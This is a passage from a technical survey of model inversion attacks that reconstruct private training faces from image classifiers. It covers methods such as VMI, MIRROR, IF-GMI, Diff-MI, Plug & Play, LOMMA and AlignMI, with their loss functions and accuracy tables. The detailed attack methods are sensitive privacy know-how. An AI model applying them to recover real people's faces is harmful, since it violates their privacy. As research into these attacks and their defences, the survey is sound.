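But KEDMI's objective doesn't reward variety. If one code is best, $\sigma$ should shrink towards zero until every draw gives the same face. In *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022) point this out and propose an objective that prevents it. Their attack, VMI, uses variational inference, which approximates a hard-to-compute distribution with the closest match from a family of simpler ones.

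The distribution they want is $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of each image given the target's class. They measure how far a candidate distribution $q$ is from it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Bayes' rule splits that divergence into a term for the class, a term for plausibility and a constant. Replacing images with latent codes gives the objective

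$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[-\log f_k(G(z))\big] + \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\big\Vert\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is the identity loss from GMI, averaged over codes drawn from $q$. The second is a penalty for moving away from $p(z)$, the distribution of random codes on which the generator trained. If $q$ is a normal distribution, each number in the code contributes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\big)$$

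This is zero when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, which is where the random codes start. Moving $\mu$ to 3 raises it to 4.5. It also grows without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero, which keeps the distribution from collapsing onto a single code.

The weight $\gamma$ determines how much the classifier counts. If $q$ could take any shape, the best choice would be

$$q(z) \propto p(z)\, f_k(G(z))^{1/\gamma}$$

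Suppose that 90 per cent of random codes give ordinary faces, each with a confidence score of 0.2 for the target, and 10 per cent give unusual faces with a score of 0.8. At $\gamma = 1$, which is Bayes' rule, 69 per cent of the codes drawn from $q$ give ordinary faces. This share falls to 36 per cent at $\gamma = 0.5$, and at $\gamma = 0.1$ almost all the faces are unusual. If $\gamma$ is very large, the classifier has little effect and the share of ordinary faces approaches 90 per cent.

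GMI corresponds to a version of this objective in which $q$ is a single code and the discriminator supplies the prior. Pixel search is the version with no generator and $\gamma = 0$. Wang and colleagues treat $\gamma$ as adjustable because classifiers are often overconfident and public faces may not have the same mix of features as private ones.

In VMI's main test on faces, the target was a ResNet trained on the 1,000 most photographed people in CelebA, at 64×64 pixels. The attack's best accuracy was 58 per cent, with $\gamma$ at zero. Accuracy fell to 55 per cent at $\gamma = 0.001$ and 39 per cent at $\gamma = 0.1$, while a measure of the variety among faces of the same person rose slightly, from 0.54 to 0.59. The KL term therefore increased variety, as intended, but didn't make the attack more accurate in this version.

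Most of the gain in accuracy came from a better generator. Replacing an older generator with the more powerful StyleGAN, which produces very realistic faces, raised accuracy from 24 to 57 per cent when $q$ was a simple normal distribution and $\gamma$ was zero. Letting $q$ take more complicated shapes added nine percentage points with the older generator but only one with StyleGAN. Zhou and colleagues also find across the literature that stronger generative priors give better reconstructions.

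VMI's accuracy varied with the target, from 33 per cent on a VGG network to 90 per cent on a classifier built on ArcFace, a face recogniser already trained on a large collection. GMI's accuracy on the main target was 7 per cent, far below Zhang and colleagues' results. Wang and colleagues wrote their own version of GMI because the original code wasn't public, and they mention differences in the data split, target classifier and settings as possible reasons for the gap. Gaps this large make it unsafe to rank attacks by scores from separate papers, even on the same dataset.

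### StyleGAN and larger faces

An attacker doesn't have to train a generator. Struppek and colleagues showed with their Plug & Play attack that one ready-made StyleGAN could be used to attack many target classifiers. StyleGAN also produces images of up to 1024×1024 pixels, whereas the original generators in GMI, KEDMI and PLG-MI produce 64×64 images.

An and colleagues argue that giving GMI a higher-resolution generator isn't enough. In an ordinary generator, faces with the same nose shape come from codes scattered across many small regions, so a small step may change several features at once and the search easily gets stuck. When they tried it, the larger faces looked unnatural and didn't resemble the targets.

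StyleGAN separates the features better. Its mapping network converts the random code $z$ into another code, $w$. A second network builds the picture in stages, from a fixed 4×4 pattern up to the full resolution. At each stage, $w$ sets the mean and variance of the feature maps. The early stages mostly control pose and face shape, and the later ones control fine detail. An attacker can search over $w$ directly, and can use a different $w$ at each stage.

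A search over $w$ can easily reach values that no $z$ would have produced. The generator never trained on such codes, so the image may not look like a face. Unusual codes are easy to recognise in $z$, whose numbers come from a known normal distribution, but the mapping network turns this into a complicated distribution of $w$, which makes them harder to recognise.

MIRROR solves this by clipping the codes. It converts $w$ into an auxiliary space inside StyleGAN where the codes approximately follow a multivariate normal distribution. There, the attacker can estimate the usual range of each number from a sample of random codes and pull back any number that leaves it. Suppose one number has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the limit is one standard deviation. If the search pushes it to 4, clipping sets it back to 1.2, and the search continues from there. Clipping has a similar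 effect to VMI's KL penalty, but it sets a hard limit instead of a penalty that rises gradually.

An and colleagues also switch off some of the target classifier's units at random during the search, so that a high score can't depend on just a few of them. They tested MIRROR on six classifiers and three face datasets, with a StyleGAN that makes 1024×1024 images. On average, other classifiers matched its faces to the right person 15 times as often as faces from earlier methods. In a user study, 88.4 per cent preferred MIRROR's faces. Another version of the attack uses a genetic search instead of gradients.

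In *A Closer Look at GAN Priors*, Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2024) search inside the generator as well as over its input codes. Their attack, IF-GMI, first draws random codes and keeps those whose faces still score well after random cropping, resizing and flipping. It then improves $w$ by gradient steps, as earlier attacks do.

Next, it runs only the first block of the generator and takes the block's output, a grid of intermediate features. The search adjusts those features, together with $w$, to raise the target's score on the finished image. When it has done this for a fixed number of steps, it passes the result through the next block and repeats the process there. At each stage, the features $h$ have to stay close to their starting values $h_0$:

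$$\sum_i |h_i - h_{0,i}| \le r$$

The intermediate features can represent faces that no input code would produce, because the attacker can change one area of the grid without changing the rest. If the attacker continues the optimisation through too many blocks, fine details can fit the target classifier's peculiarities and make the images unrealistic, while stopping too early loses some of the benefit.

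Qiu and colleagues tested IF-GMI on 224×224 photographs. The target was a ResNet-152 trained on 1,000 people from CelebA, and the StyleGAN had trained on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 high-quality photographs of faces. IF-GMI reached 91.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.6 for Plug & Play. In a smaller test on 100 people, removing the search over intermediate features lowered accuracy from 94.7 to 80.3 per cent. Removing the limit on how far the features could move lowered it only from 94.7 to 94.5.

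One weakness in the attack's setup is that they chose the number of blocks to search by running trial attacks on ten people and comparing the results, including attack accuracy. Measuring attack accuracy requires an evaluator trained on the private photographs, which a real attacker wouldn't have. A fixed number of blocks might work nearly as well, but the reported scores don't show whether it would.

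### Diffusion models bring the search back to pixels

Faces found by searching over latent codes tend to become less realistic as the search continues. Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models*, tracked the codes during a PLG-MI attack. The codes started out spread across the normal distribution that the generator had trained on, then moved away from it and gathered in tight clusters, while the faces became visibly worse. PLG-MI's final search has no realism term to limit this drift.

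Li and colleagues' attack, Diff-MI, replaces the generator with a diffusion model, which is trained to predict the random noise added to photographs. To generate an image, it normally starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. The attacker trains the model on public photographs with the same kind of pseudo-labels as in PLG-MI, so that it learns the appearance of strangers who resemble each private person.

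The attacker then fine-tunes the model with the target classifier, rewarding it for images that the classifier assigns to the requested person. Li and colleagues found that adjusting every layer produced meaningless images, because it undid what the model had learned about removing noise. They therefore adjusted only five layers in the middle of the network and the part that handles the labels.

The final search works on the pixels of a candidate image $x$, like MI-Face, but it has a learned model of faces to guide it. At each step it adds noise $\epsilon$ to the image and measures how well the diffusion model predicts that noise:

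$$L_{\text{prior}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\, y,\, t) \rVert^2\big], \qquad x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction, $t$ is the noise level and $a_t$ determines how much of the image remains. If $x$ resembles the photographs with pseudo-label $y$, the prediction is usually good, so the loss is low. The search adds the classifier's loss for the target to this loss and adjusts the pixels to reduce the sum. It starts at high noise levels, where only the overall layout of a face remains, and moves to lower ones, where details matter. A final round of small changes raises the classifier's score further.

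On CelebA at 64×64, Diff-MI was slightly less accurate than PLG-MI but produced more realistic images. Its accuracy was 93 per cent on VGG16, 97 on ResNet-152 and 95 on face.evoLVe, while PLG-MI reached 97 on VGG16 and nearly 100 on the other two. Diff-MI's Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far the feature statistics of generated images are from those of real photographs, was 20 per cent lower on average.

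Diff-MI also works at 224×224. With FFHQ as the public images and a ResNet-152 trained on CelebA as the target, it reached 91 per cent, compared with 77 for Plug & Play. But the attacker has to train and fine-tune a model for each target classifier, whereas a ready-made StyleGAN can be used for all of them.

### When the public faces are different

Most of the highest scores come from attacks in which the private and public images belong to the same collection, with similar lighting, framing and image quality. A real attacker may not have such a good match. Li and colleagues tested four attacks on a ResNet-152 trained on CelebA, with all images at 64×64 pixels, and changed only the source of the public images.

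| Attack | Public images from CelebA | From FFHQ | From FaceScrub |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | 36% | 15% | 19% |
| KEDMI | 69% | 45% | 52% |
| PLG-MI | 99.7% | 97% | 97% |
| Diff-MI | 97% | 95% | 90% |

These scores are from 2024, so they don't measure the best attack in late 2026. They show that a mismatch hurt the older attacks much more. PLG-MI and Diff-MI use the target classifier both to sort the public photographs and to train the generator, which may let them make better use of the useful features of the public faces.

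Yuan and colleagues' earlier tests gave very different results for FaceScrub. On the same type of target, PLG-MI reached only 68 per cent with FaceScrub, and KEDMI reached 15 per cent. Li and colleagues used a cleaned and aligned copy of FaceScrub, which could explain much of the difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that poor lighting, low resolution and partly visible faces make FaceScrub harder to use.

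Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect with PubFig83, where more people wear sunglasses than in CelebA. Judging by the baseline scores, they ran this test on photographs with the middle of the face blocked out. Accuracy on VGG16 fell from 78 per cent with public images from CelebA to 48 with PubFig83, then recovered to 67 after they rotated the public faces to level the eyes and cropped out the background. Some of the apparent difference between groups of people therefore comes from how the photographs are framed, which an attacker can correct.

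The number of public photographs seems to matter less. In the same tests, Zhang and colleagues cut the public set from 1,000 people to 100, and accuracy on VGG16 fell from 78 to 72 per cent. But these attacks started from most of a real photograph, so a small public set might reduce accuracy more when the attacker has no part of the photograph.

Qiu and colleagues tried a much larger mismatch. They compared a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ with one trained on MetFaces, which contains 1,336 faces from artworks in the Metropolitan Museum of Art. The target was a ResNet-18 trained on 224×224 images of all 530 people in FaceScrub.

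| Attack | Generator trained on photographs (FFHQ) | Generator trained on artworks (MetFaces) |
|---|---|---|
| GMI | 13.1% | 3.8% |
| KEDMI | 12.7% | 0.3% |
| PLG-MI | 75.8% | 43.8% |
| Plug & Play | 96.2% | 62.8% |
| IF-GMI | 97.9% | 94.9% |

The first three attacks are at a disadvantage even in the first column, because Qiu and colleagues had to add layers to generators designed for 64×64 images. The comparison between Plug & Play and IF-GMI is fairer, since both use StyleGAN. Searching the intermediate features added less than two points with photographs and 32 points with artworks.

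IF-GMI's gain on artworks probably isn't specific to one evaluator. Qiu and colleagues also compared the reconstructions with the private photographs using FaceNet, a separately trained face recogniser. The average distance to the closest photograph of the target fell from 1.035 with Plug & Play to 0.838 with IF-GMI.

### Rare faces and faces out of reach

A mismatch can leave the generator making the target's face only very rarely, or with no code that produces it at all. Wang and colleagues assume that only the first problem arises. Their common generator assumption is that private faces are all close to faces the generator can make, although the mix of features may differ between private and generated faces. They think this usually holds for model inversion, for example when the public images cover faces in general and the private ones show celebrities.

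*Pseudo-Private Data Guided Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) addresses the first problem. Its method, PPDG-MI, runs an ordinary attack first and keeps the reconstructions that give the most stable results. It uses these in place of the private photographs to retune the generator slightly, so that the generator makes similar faces more often. A new search is then more likely to find faces close to the target's.

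For example, suppose only one random code in 10,000 gives a face with the target's combination of features. If retuning raises that to one in 100, about ten of 1,000 starting codes will give such a face, whereas before probably none would have. The paper reports improvements over the best attacks of the time. However, the first reconstructions must be roughly right, because retuning also makes any error they share, such as the wrong nose, more common.

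When no code produces the target's face, the search can only return the face with the lowest loss among those the generator can produce. Chen and colleagues give an example with handwritten digits, in which the target classifier was trained on the digits 0 to 4 and the generator on 5 to 9. GMI's attempts to recover a "0" tended to produce a "6".

The classifier gave this "6" a high score for "0" because it had not been trained on 6s and had no class for them. An evaluator trained on all ten digits did not make this mistake, and GMI's attack accuracy was 8 per cent. With faces, such a failure could produce a convincing portrait of somebody who shares only a few features with the target.

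KEDMI did recover a recognisable "0" in this test, although its generator had also trained only on 5 to 9, and it reached 68 per cent overall. A generator can learn curves and loops from its training images and combine them in new ways, and the soft labels favoured the parts useful for telling 0 to 4 apart. Zhang and colleagues had reported 80 per cent for GMI with the private and public digits swapped, after creating extra public images by blending existing ones. So what an attack can recover depends on how the generator trains and how freely it can combine what it has learned, as well as on which classes are missing from the public images.

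IF-GMI's results with artworks fit this explanation. Its search can change intermediate features that the input codes can't control separately, so it can produce a wider range of faces with the same generator. But the later blocks must still be able to turn those features into a realistic image.

It is harder to say which real people's faces an attack could not recover, because the tests with FFHQ, FaceScrub and MetFaces replace the whole public collection at once, which changes lighting, framing and image quality along with the mix of faces. To find out whether an attack fails for people with a facial scar, for example, researchers would have to remove scarred faces from the public images and keep everything else the same. They would also have to report the results for people with scars separately, because an average over 1,000 people could stay high even if the attack failed for everyone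 with a scar.

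## The objective function, and why the search stalls or overfits

The generator limits which faces a search can find. The faces the search returns also depend on its objective function, the latent codes it starts from, and how the attacker chooses among the results. Struppek and colleagues changed all three in their Plug & Play attack (PPA) and measured how much each change contributed.

### The three stages of PPA

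PPA begins by drawing 2,000 random latent codes, or 5,000 if the target classifier was trained on 1,000 people from CelebA. StyleGAN turns each code into a face, which the attack crops and shrinks to suit the classifier. The attack then records the classifier's confidence score for each person, averaged over the face and its mirror image. For each target person, it keeps the 200 codes from this same batch with the highest scores.

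In the second stage, the attack improves each of the 200 codes by gradient steps, taking 50 steps for most attacks on FaceScrub classifiers. PPA uses the same code $w$ at every layer of StyleGAN, so it adjusts only 512 numbers per code. At each step, the attack takes the central 800×800 pixels of the generated image, shrinks them to 224×224, and then takes a random crop covering 90 to 100 per cent of the area. Changing the crop at each step should favour a real likeness over a pattern that fools the classifier only at one exact position.

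This search has no realism loss. Struppek and colleagues left out the discriminator because it would make the images look more like the public photographs, which may differ from the private ones.

By the end of the search, nearly every image scores close to 1.0 for the target, including images that look nothing like the person. The last stage is meant to remove those images. It takes 100 random crops of each image, covering 50 to 90 per cent of the area and slightly stretched, and averages the target's score over them. The attack returns the 50 images with the highest averages. These crops alter the image more than the ones used in the search, because the search may have fitted the images to its own crops.

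Struppek and colleagues tried this test on the three failed faces from their paper, all of which the classifier had originally given near-perfect scores. Their average scores fell to nearly zero. An attacker can therefore catch some failures without an evaluator and without knowing what the target looks like.

### What each part contributes

Struppek and colleagues compared PPA with three earlier attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, and all four attacks used generators trained on FFHQ. PPA reached 88 per cent attack accuracy, VMI 62, GMI 13 and KEDMI 6. PPA and VMI used the same StyleGAN, so the gap between them can't be due to the generator. But PPA kept the best 50 of 200 images per person, whereas the other attacks produced 50, so some of its lead probably comes from having more images to choose from.

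PPA was also faster. It produced 200 faces in about five minutes on one GPU, while VMI took 35 minutes to fit even its simpler distribution for one person.

With a ready-made StyleGAN, PPA reached 93 to 95 per cent on three larger FaceScrub classifiers and 73 to 83 per cent on three CelebA classifiers. Struppek and colleagues then changed one part of the attack at a time, using a FaceScrub classifier called ResNeSt-101:

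| Change to PPA | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| No random cropping during the search | 92% |
| Starting codes picked at random | 90% |
| No central crop | 84% |
| Images shrunk to 168 pixels instead of 224 | 81% |
| No final selection | 80% |
| Discriminator added to the objective | 79% |
| Cross-entropy as the loss | 76% |

Random cropping during the search made little difference, perhaps because the final selection removes many of the failures that cropping would have prevented. The largest drop came from replacing PPA's loss function with cross-entropy, which GMI, KEDMI and VMI use.

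### Why the search stalls

Write $o_k$ for the target's logit and $p_k$ for the target's confidence score. Cross-entropy is $-\log p_k$, and its derivative with respect to the target's logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_k} = p_k - 1$$

At a score of 50 per cent, the gradient with respect to the logit is −0.5, which pushes the logit up strongly. The gradient shrinks to −0.01 at 99 per cent and −0.001 at 99.9 per cent, which is known as the vanishing gradient problem. Most visible changes happen while the score is still low, so a face that reaches 99 per cent with the wrong nose will probably keep it.

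Struppek and colleagues ran searches for ten targets with cross-entropy and with their own loss. Both losses led to high scores, but with cross-entropy the gradient quickly shrank, and in the example they show, a badly chosen starting face hardly changed.

The size of the gradient may not be the whole explanation. PPA uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so if the whole gradient shrinks evenly, the steps should stay about the same length until the gradient becomes extremely small. The losses also weigh the other people's logits differently, which changes the direction of the steps as well as their size. Struppek and colleagues tried larger steps with cross-entropy, but some faces still didn't change and others became unrealistic.

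### Losses with a more lasting gradient

PPA's own loss comes from hyperbolic geometry, in which distances grow very quickly towards the edge of a ball. It divides the logits by the sum of their absolute values to give a list $u$, and measures the Poincaré distance from $u$ to a list $v$ that has 0.9999 for the target and zero for everybody else:

$$L_{\text{Poincaré}} = \text{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert u - v\rVert_2^2}{(1-\lVert u\rVert_2^2)(1-\lVert v\rVert_2^2)}\right)$$

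This distance would fall to zero only if the target's logit made up nearly the whole sum, which is much harder to achieve than a high confidence score. Suppose the target's logit is 15 and the other 529 people's logits are all 1. The confidence score is above 99.9 per cent, but the target's logit makes up less than 3 per cent of the sum. The Poincaré distance is still about 9.9, so the search can reduce it much further.

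Yuan and colleagues chose the maximum-margin loss for PLG-MI. It subtracts the target's logit from the highest of the others:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -o_k + \max_{j \neq k} o_j$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to the target's logit is −1 at every confidence level. The search also has to lower the closest rival's logit, which favours features that distinguish the two people. Li and colleagues' Diff-MI uses several of the closest rivals instead of one, to make more use of the classifier's output.

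Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, drop the rivals altogether. Cross-entropy can fall because the target's logit rises or because the others fall, and they argue that only the first brings an image closer to the target's photographs. The early network visualisations on ImageNet maximised the logit for much the same reason. Here the logit is $\phi(x)\cdot w_k$, where $\phi(x)$ is the list of features that the classifier computes just before its last layer and $w_k$ is the target's weights in that layer. The loss is

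$$L_{\text{logit}} = -\phi(x)\cdot w_k + \lambda\lVert \phi(x) - \phi_{\text{ref}}\rVert_2^2$$

The second term is a penalty that keeps the features near a reference value, $\phi_{\text{ref}}$, which the attacker estimates from public images. Without it, the search could lower the loss just by making all the features larger.

Cross-entropy can also be repaired with a small change. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, use negative label smoothing, which asks for slightly more than 100 per cent for the target and slightly less than zero for everybody else. They borrowed the idea from a defence that trains classifiers in this way. With $C$ classes and a smoothing value $\alpha$ of −0.05, the loss is

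$$L_\alpha = -\sum_j q_j \log p_j, \qquad q_k = 1 - \alpha + \frac{\alpha}{C}, \qquad q_{j \neq k} = \frac{\alpha}{C}$$

The derivative with respect to the target's logit is $p_k - q_k$. With 530 classes, $q_k$ is about 1.05. A confidence score can't exceed 1, so the gradient never disappears.

| Loss | Derivative for the target's logit at 50% confidence | At 99% | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.5 | −0.01 | −0.001 |
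| Cross-entropy with smoothing of −0.05 | −0.55 | −0.06 | −0.051 |
| Maximum margin | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Logit maximisation, before the penalty | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Smith and colleagues wanted attacks that work on defended classifiers, but they also tested undefended ones. On a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, standard PPA reached 82 per cent. With cross-entropy and a learning rate (the setting for step size) ten times higher, it reached 86 per cent. Adding negative smoothing, with nothing else changed, raised this by 11 points to 97 per cent. Cross-entropy doesn't look much worse than the Poincaré loss here, so its poor results in the PPA tests may come partly from the step size.

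The same changes made IF-GMI worse. On the same classifier, its accuracy fell from 98 per cent to 91 with negative smoothing and to 78 with plain cross-entropy. Smith and colleagues suspect that a tenfold increase in the learning rate isn't the best choice for every attack.

A search can also stall because the classifier is too confident about the wrong faces. *Confidently Wrong* calls this premature saturation, in which the score reaches its maximum while the face is still far from the target, and the gradient then fades. The paper tested this by dividing all of an undefended classifier's logits by a number below 1, which makes the confidence scores more extreme without changing any predicted class. PPA's accuracy fell from 90 to 56 per cent.

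Vanishing gradients may not have caused this drop. The Poincaré loss depends only on the ratios between the logits, which don't change when all the logits are divided by the same number. If the attack used this loss, PPA's standard one, sharpening could have affected only the choice of starting codes and final images, which both rely on confidence scores.

### Overfitting to one classifier

A lasting gradient doesn't help if the resulting image suits only the target classifier. Nguyen and colleagues call this model inversion overfitting, which they define as a reconstruction fitting the target classifier too closely, adapting to random variation in its weights instead of capturing the person's features. Such an image should do badly on another classifier trained to recognise the same people.

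In one test for overfitting, 1,500 faces that KEDMI had recovered from a ResNet-152 were shown to a VGG16 trained on the same private photographs. For 26.7 per cent of the faces, the loss was low on the ResNet-152 but high on the VGG16. The two classifiers can differ for reasons other than overfitting, so this isn't an exact measure of how many images were overfitted, but it suggests that the problem is common.

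Attacking both classifiers at once would help, as it did for Chen and colleagues with three, but an attacker rarely has several classifiers trained on the same people. Nguyen and colleagues make the extra ones by knowledge distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate an existing one. They run public photographs through the target classifier and train three smaller networks of a different design, EfficientNet-B0, B1 and B2, to give the same outputs. The search then minimises the average loss over all four:

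$$L_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{4}\Big(L_{\text{target}} + L_{\text{B0}} + L_{\text{B1}} + L_{\text{B2}}\Big)$$

An image that exploits a quirk of the target classifier's weights scores poorly on the copies unless they share the quirk. The copies learn only from the target classifier's responses to strangers' faces, so they need no private photographs but may reproduce some of the classifier's mistakes.

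Nguyen and colleagues call the combination of logit maximisation and distilled copies LOMMA. It can be added to existing attacks without changing their generators. In these tests, the private and public photographs both came from CelebA:

| Attack and target classifier | Original | With logit loss | With distilled copies | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI on VGG16 | 19% | 70% | 52% | 78% |
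| GMI on ResNet-152 | 31% | 79% | 61% | 82% |
| GMI on face.evoLVe | 27% | 62% | 74% | 82% |
| KEDMI on VGG16 | 74% | 89% | 82% | 90% |
| KEDMI on ResNet-152 | 81% | 92% | 85% | 93% |
| KEDMI on face.evoLVe | 81% | 93% | 85% | 93% |
| VMI on ResNet-34 | 60% | 68% | 64% | 75% |

With both changes, GMI did slightly better than the original KEDMI on all three classifiers, despite its simpler generator. Much of GMI's apparent weakness therefore came from its loss function. The benefits of the two changes also overlap. Once KEDMI used the logit loss, adding the copies improved its results by only about one point or less.

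On all three classifiers, KEDMI gained more from the two changes with public photographs from FFHQ than with those from CelebA. On ResNet-152, it rose from 53 to 77 per cent with FFHQ. GMI rose from 17 to 72 per cent on the same classifier with FFHQ, but on the other two it gained less than it had with CelebA.

### What the generator does to the gradient

These remedies change the gradient that the classifier supplies. In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) study what happens to that gradient as it passes back through the generator. They plotted the gradient with respect to the pixels during PPA attacks, and it looked mostly like noise with both cross-entropy and the Poincaré loss, even though the search produces a clean face.

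A generator with a 100-number latent code can make only a thin surface of images within the space of all possible images. At any point on this surface, the image can move in at most 100 independent directions, which together form the tangent space. The generator's Jacobian, $J$, is a table of how much each pixel changes when each number in the code changes. By the chain rule, the gradient for the code is $J^\top \nabla_x L$, where $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient for the pixels. A step of size $\eta$ therefore changes the image by approximately

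$$G(z - \eta \nabla_z L) - G(z) \approx -\eta\, J J^\top \nabla_x L$$

The result always lies in the tangent space. Any part of the pixel gradient at right angles to the surface disappears.

Suppose a generator produces two-pixel images and has a single number that brightens both pixels equally. If following the classifier's gradient would change the first pixel by 3 and the second by −1, the generator can't match this, because its pixels always change together. The closest it can get is to change both by 1. The remainder, 2 for the first pixel and −2 for the second, has no effect. A pixel search would add that remainder to the image, and with a deep network most of it would be noise.

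Peng and colleagues measure how much of the gradient survives with an alignment score:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\lVert P\,\nabla_x L \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_x L \rVert}$$

where $P$ projects the gradient onto the tangent space at right angles. The score is 1 if the gradient lies entirely along the surface and 0 if none of it does. In the two-pixel example it is 0.45.

Even a random direction lies partly along the surface. If the code has $k$ numbers and the image has $d$, its expected score is about $\sqrt{k/d}$, which is 0.09 for a code of 100 numbers and a 64×64 colour image, and 0.058 for StyleGAN's 512 numbers and a 224×224 image. The gradients of ordinary classifiers scored only slightly higher, and stayed low throughout the search even as the classifier's confidence rose. At a score of 0.09, less than 1 per cent of the gradient's squared length is useful to the search.

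### Does better alignment make a classifier leak more?

Peng and colleagues predicted that a classifier would be easier to invert if its gradients were better aligned with the generator's surface. To test this, they fine-tuned classifiers of 100 people with an extra reward for alignment. The generator that an attacker will use isn't known during training, so they estimated the surface of realistic images with part of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. They then attacked the classifiers with GMI, using the logit loss and a StyleGAN. These are the results for one network design, FaceNet:

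| Classifier | Alignment during training | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.175 | 96.5% | 77.9% |
| Slightly more aligned | 0.253 | 94.9% | 79.7% |
| More aligned | 0.339 | 93.8% | 80.8% |
| Most aligned | 0.406 | 91.8% | 69.7% |

Attack accuracy rose at first even though the classifiers were becoming less accurate, which supports the prediction. But the rise was less than three points, and Peng and colleagues attacked each classifier only once. The fall at the end may be due to the loss of test accuracy, since a classifier that recognises people less well holds less information about them. A ResNet-152 showed the same rise and fall.

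Smith and colleagues tested 48 classifiers, many with defences, and found that attack accuracy rose only weakly with alignment. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the relationship scored 0.24 on the 16 classifiers used to estimate it and 0.09 on the other 32. They point out that the alignment score depends on the generator, the loss and the path of a particular search, as well as on the classifier. Alignment may explain how a search makes progress but be a poor predictor of which classifiers leak.

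### Averaging out the noise

An attacker can't retrain the target classifier, but can try to clean up its gradient. Peng and colleagues do this with AlignMI, which replaces the gradient at a single image with the average over many slightly altered copies:

$$\tilde{\nabla} L(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \nabla L(x_i)$$

Noise that differs from copy to copy tends to cancel, while whatever the gradients have in common remains. One version of AlignMI adds random noise to each copy. The other crops, flips or slightly rotates it. The main tests used 50 copies per step and added each version to PPA, with 224×224 images:

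| Target classifier | PPA | With noisy copies | With cropped, flipped and rotated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CelebA | 86% | 88% | 91% |
| DenseNet-121, CelebA | 82% | 86% | 89% |
| ResNeSt-50, CelebA | 71% | 76% | 79% |
| ResNet-18, FaceScrub | 82% | 84% | 94% |
| DenseNet-121, FaceScrub | 76% | 80% | 85% |
| ResNeSt-50, FaceScrub | 71% | 73% | 84% |

Both versions also raised the alignment score. Noise probably helps less because classifiers don't normally train on noisy photographs and are less certain about them. The cropped copies may also help for a reason that has little to do with geometry, since they force the face to score well in many positions, as PPA's own random crops do. Peng and colleagues left out PPA's final selection to score every image, so the gain over the full attack could be smaller.

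The attacks took 1.5 to 3.1 times as long. An attacker could save some of that time by using fewer copies. In a separate test on the DenseNet-121 trained on FaceScrub, 20 copies raised accuracy from 78 to 88 per cent, and 150 copies did no better.

Results on 64×64 images were mixed. With public photographs from CelebA, noisy copies raised KEDMI with LOMMA from 60 to 77 per cent on VGG16, but by less than one point on FaceNet. With public photographs from FaceScrub, PLG-MI lost two points with noisy copies and gained four with cropped ones. The attacks also took roughly 5 to 18 times as long. Peng and colleagues suggest that some of the low-resolution faces were already so poor that altering them further left little useful signal to average.

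## Training a network to reverse the classifier

Every attack described so far searches for each target separately, and most of them need the classifier's gradients. In training-based inversion, the attacker trains one inverse network on the classifier's outputs and reuses it, which avoids both the separate searches and the need for gradients. The idea dates back to at least the 1990s. Mahendran and Vedaldi noted in 2014 that the inverse usually isn't unique, which is a difficulty for this approach as well as for search.

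### Decoders for looking inside a network

Inverse networks for modern classifiers began as a research tool. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) studied how much information about an image remains in each layer of AlexNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They trained a separate decoder for each layer to rebuild photographs from that layer's output.

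The decoder for the last layer takes 1,000 logits as input. Its first layers turn them into a 4×4 grid with 256 features in each cell. Five up-convolutional layers then each double the grid's width and height, producing a 128×128 colour picture. An up-convolution replaces each value with a 2×2 block that has the value in one corner and zeros elsewhere, then applies filters that fill the gaps.

Even the last layer kept the colours of a photograph and the rough position of objects in it. Dosovitskiy and Brox recoloured a picture of a red apple green or blue, and the decoder recovered the colour each time. They then tested the decoder with only the five largest logits, and with all the logits except those five. The quality of the picture depended little on the top five, and most of the information was in the small values for the other 995 classes. When they set every class except one to zero,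 the decoder produced something like an average of all the photographs in that class.

A search looks for an image $\hat{x}$ for which the classifier $f$ gives the same output as for the original, so that $f(\hat{x}) \approx f(x)$, whereas a decoder $g$ learns to recover the original image, so that $g(f(x)) \approx x$. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, compared the two on AlexNet's last layer, using a scale on which a randomly chosen photograph has an error of 100 per cent. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search had an output error of 9 per cent but an image error of 84 per cent. The 2015 decoder had an image error of 58 per cent.

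### Querying the classifier with public faces

The AlexNet decoders learned from the same photographs that AlexNet had trained on. An attacker doesn't have those, so Yang and colleagues used public images, mainly the 195,727 CelebA faces. Their inverse network for the FaceScrub classifier expands the 530 scores in five steps, first to a 4×4 grid and finally to a 64×64 grey image.

The attacker may not get all 530 scores for the photograph they want to rebuild. Many services return only the highest few, and people who post their scores online may leave some out. Yang and colleagues therefore truncate the scores during training, keeping the $m$ highest and setting the rest to zero. For example, if the five scores are 0.6, 0.05, 0.06, 0.2 and 0.09 and $m$ is 2, the inverse network receives (0.6, 0, 0, 0.2, 0).

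If the attacker expects to obtain $m$ scores, the inverse network $g$ trains on lists of $m$ scores:

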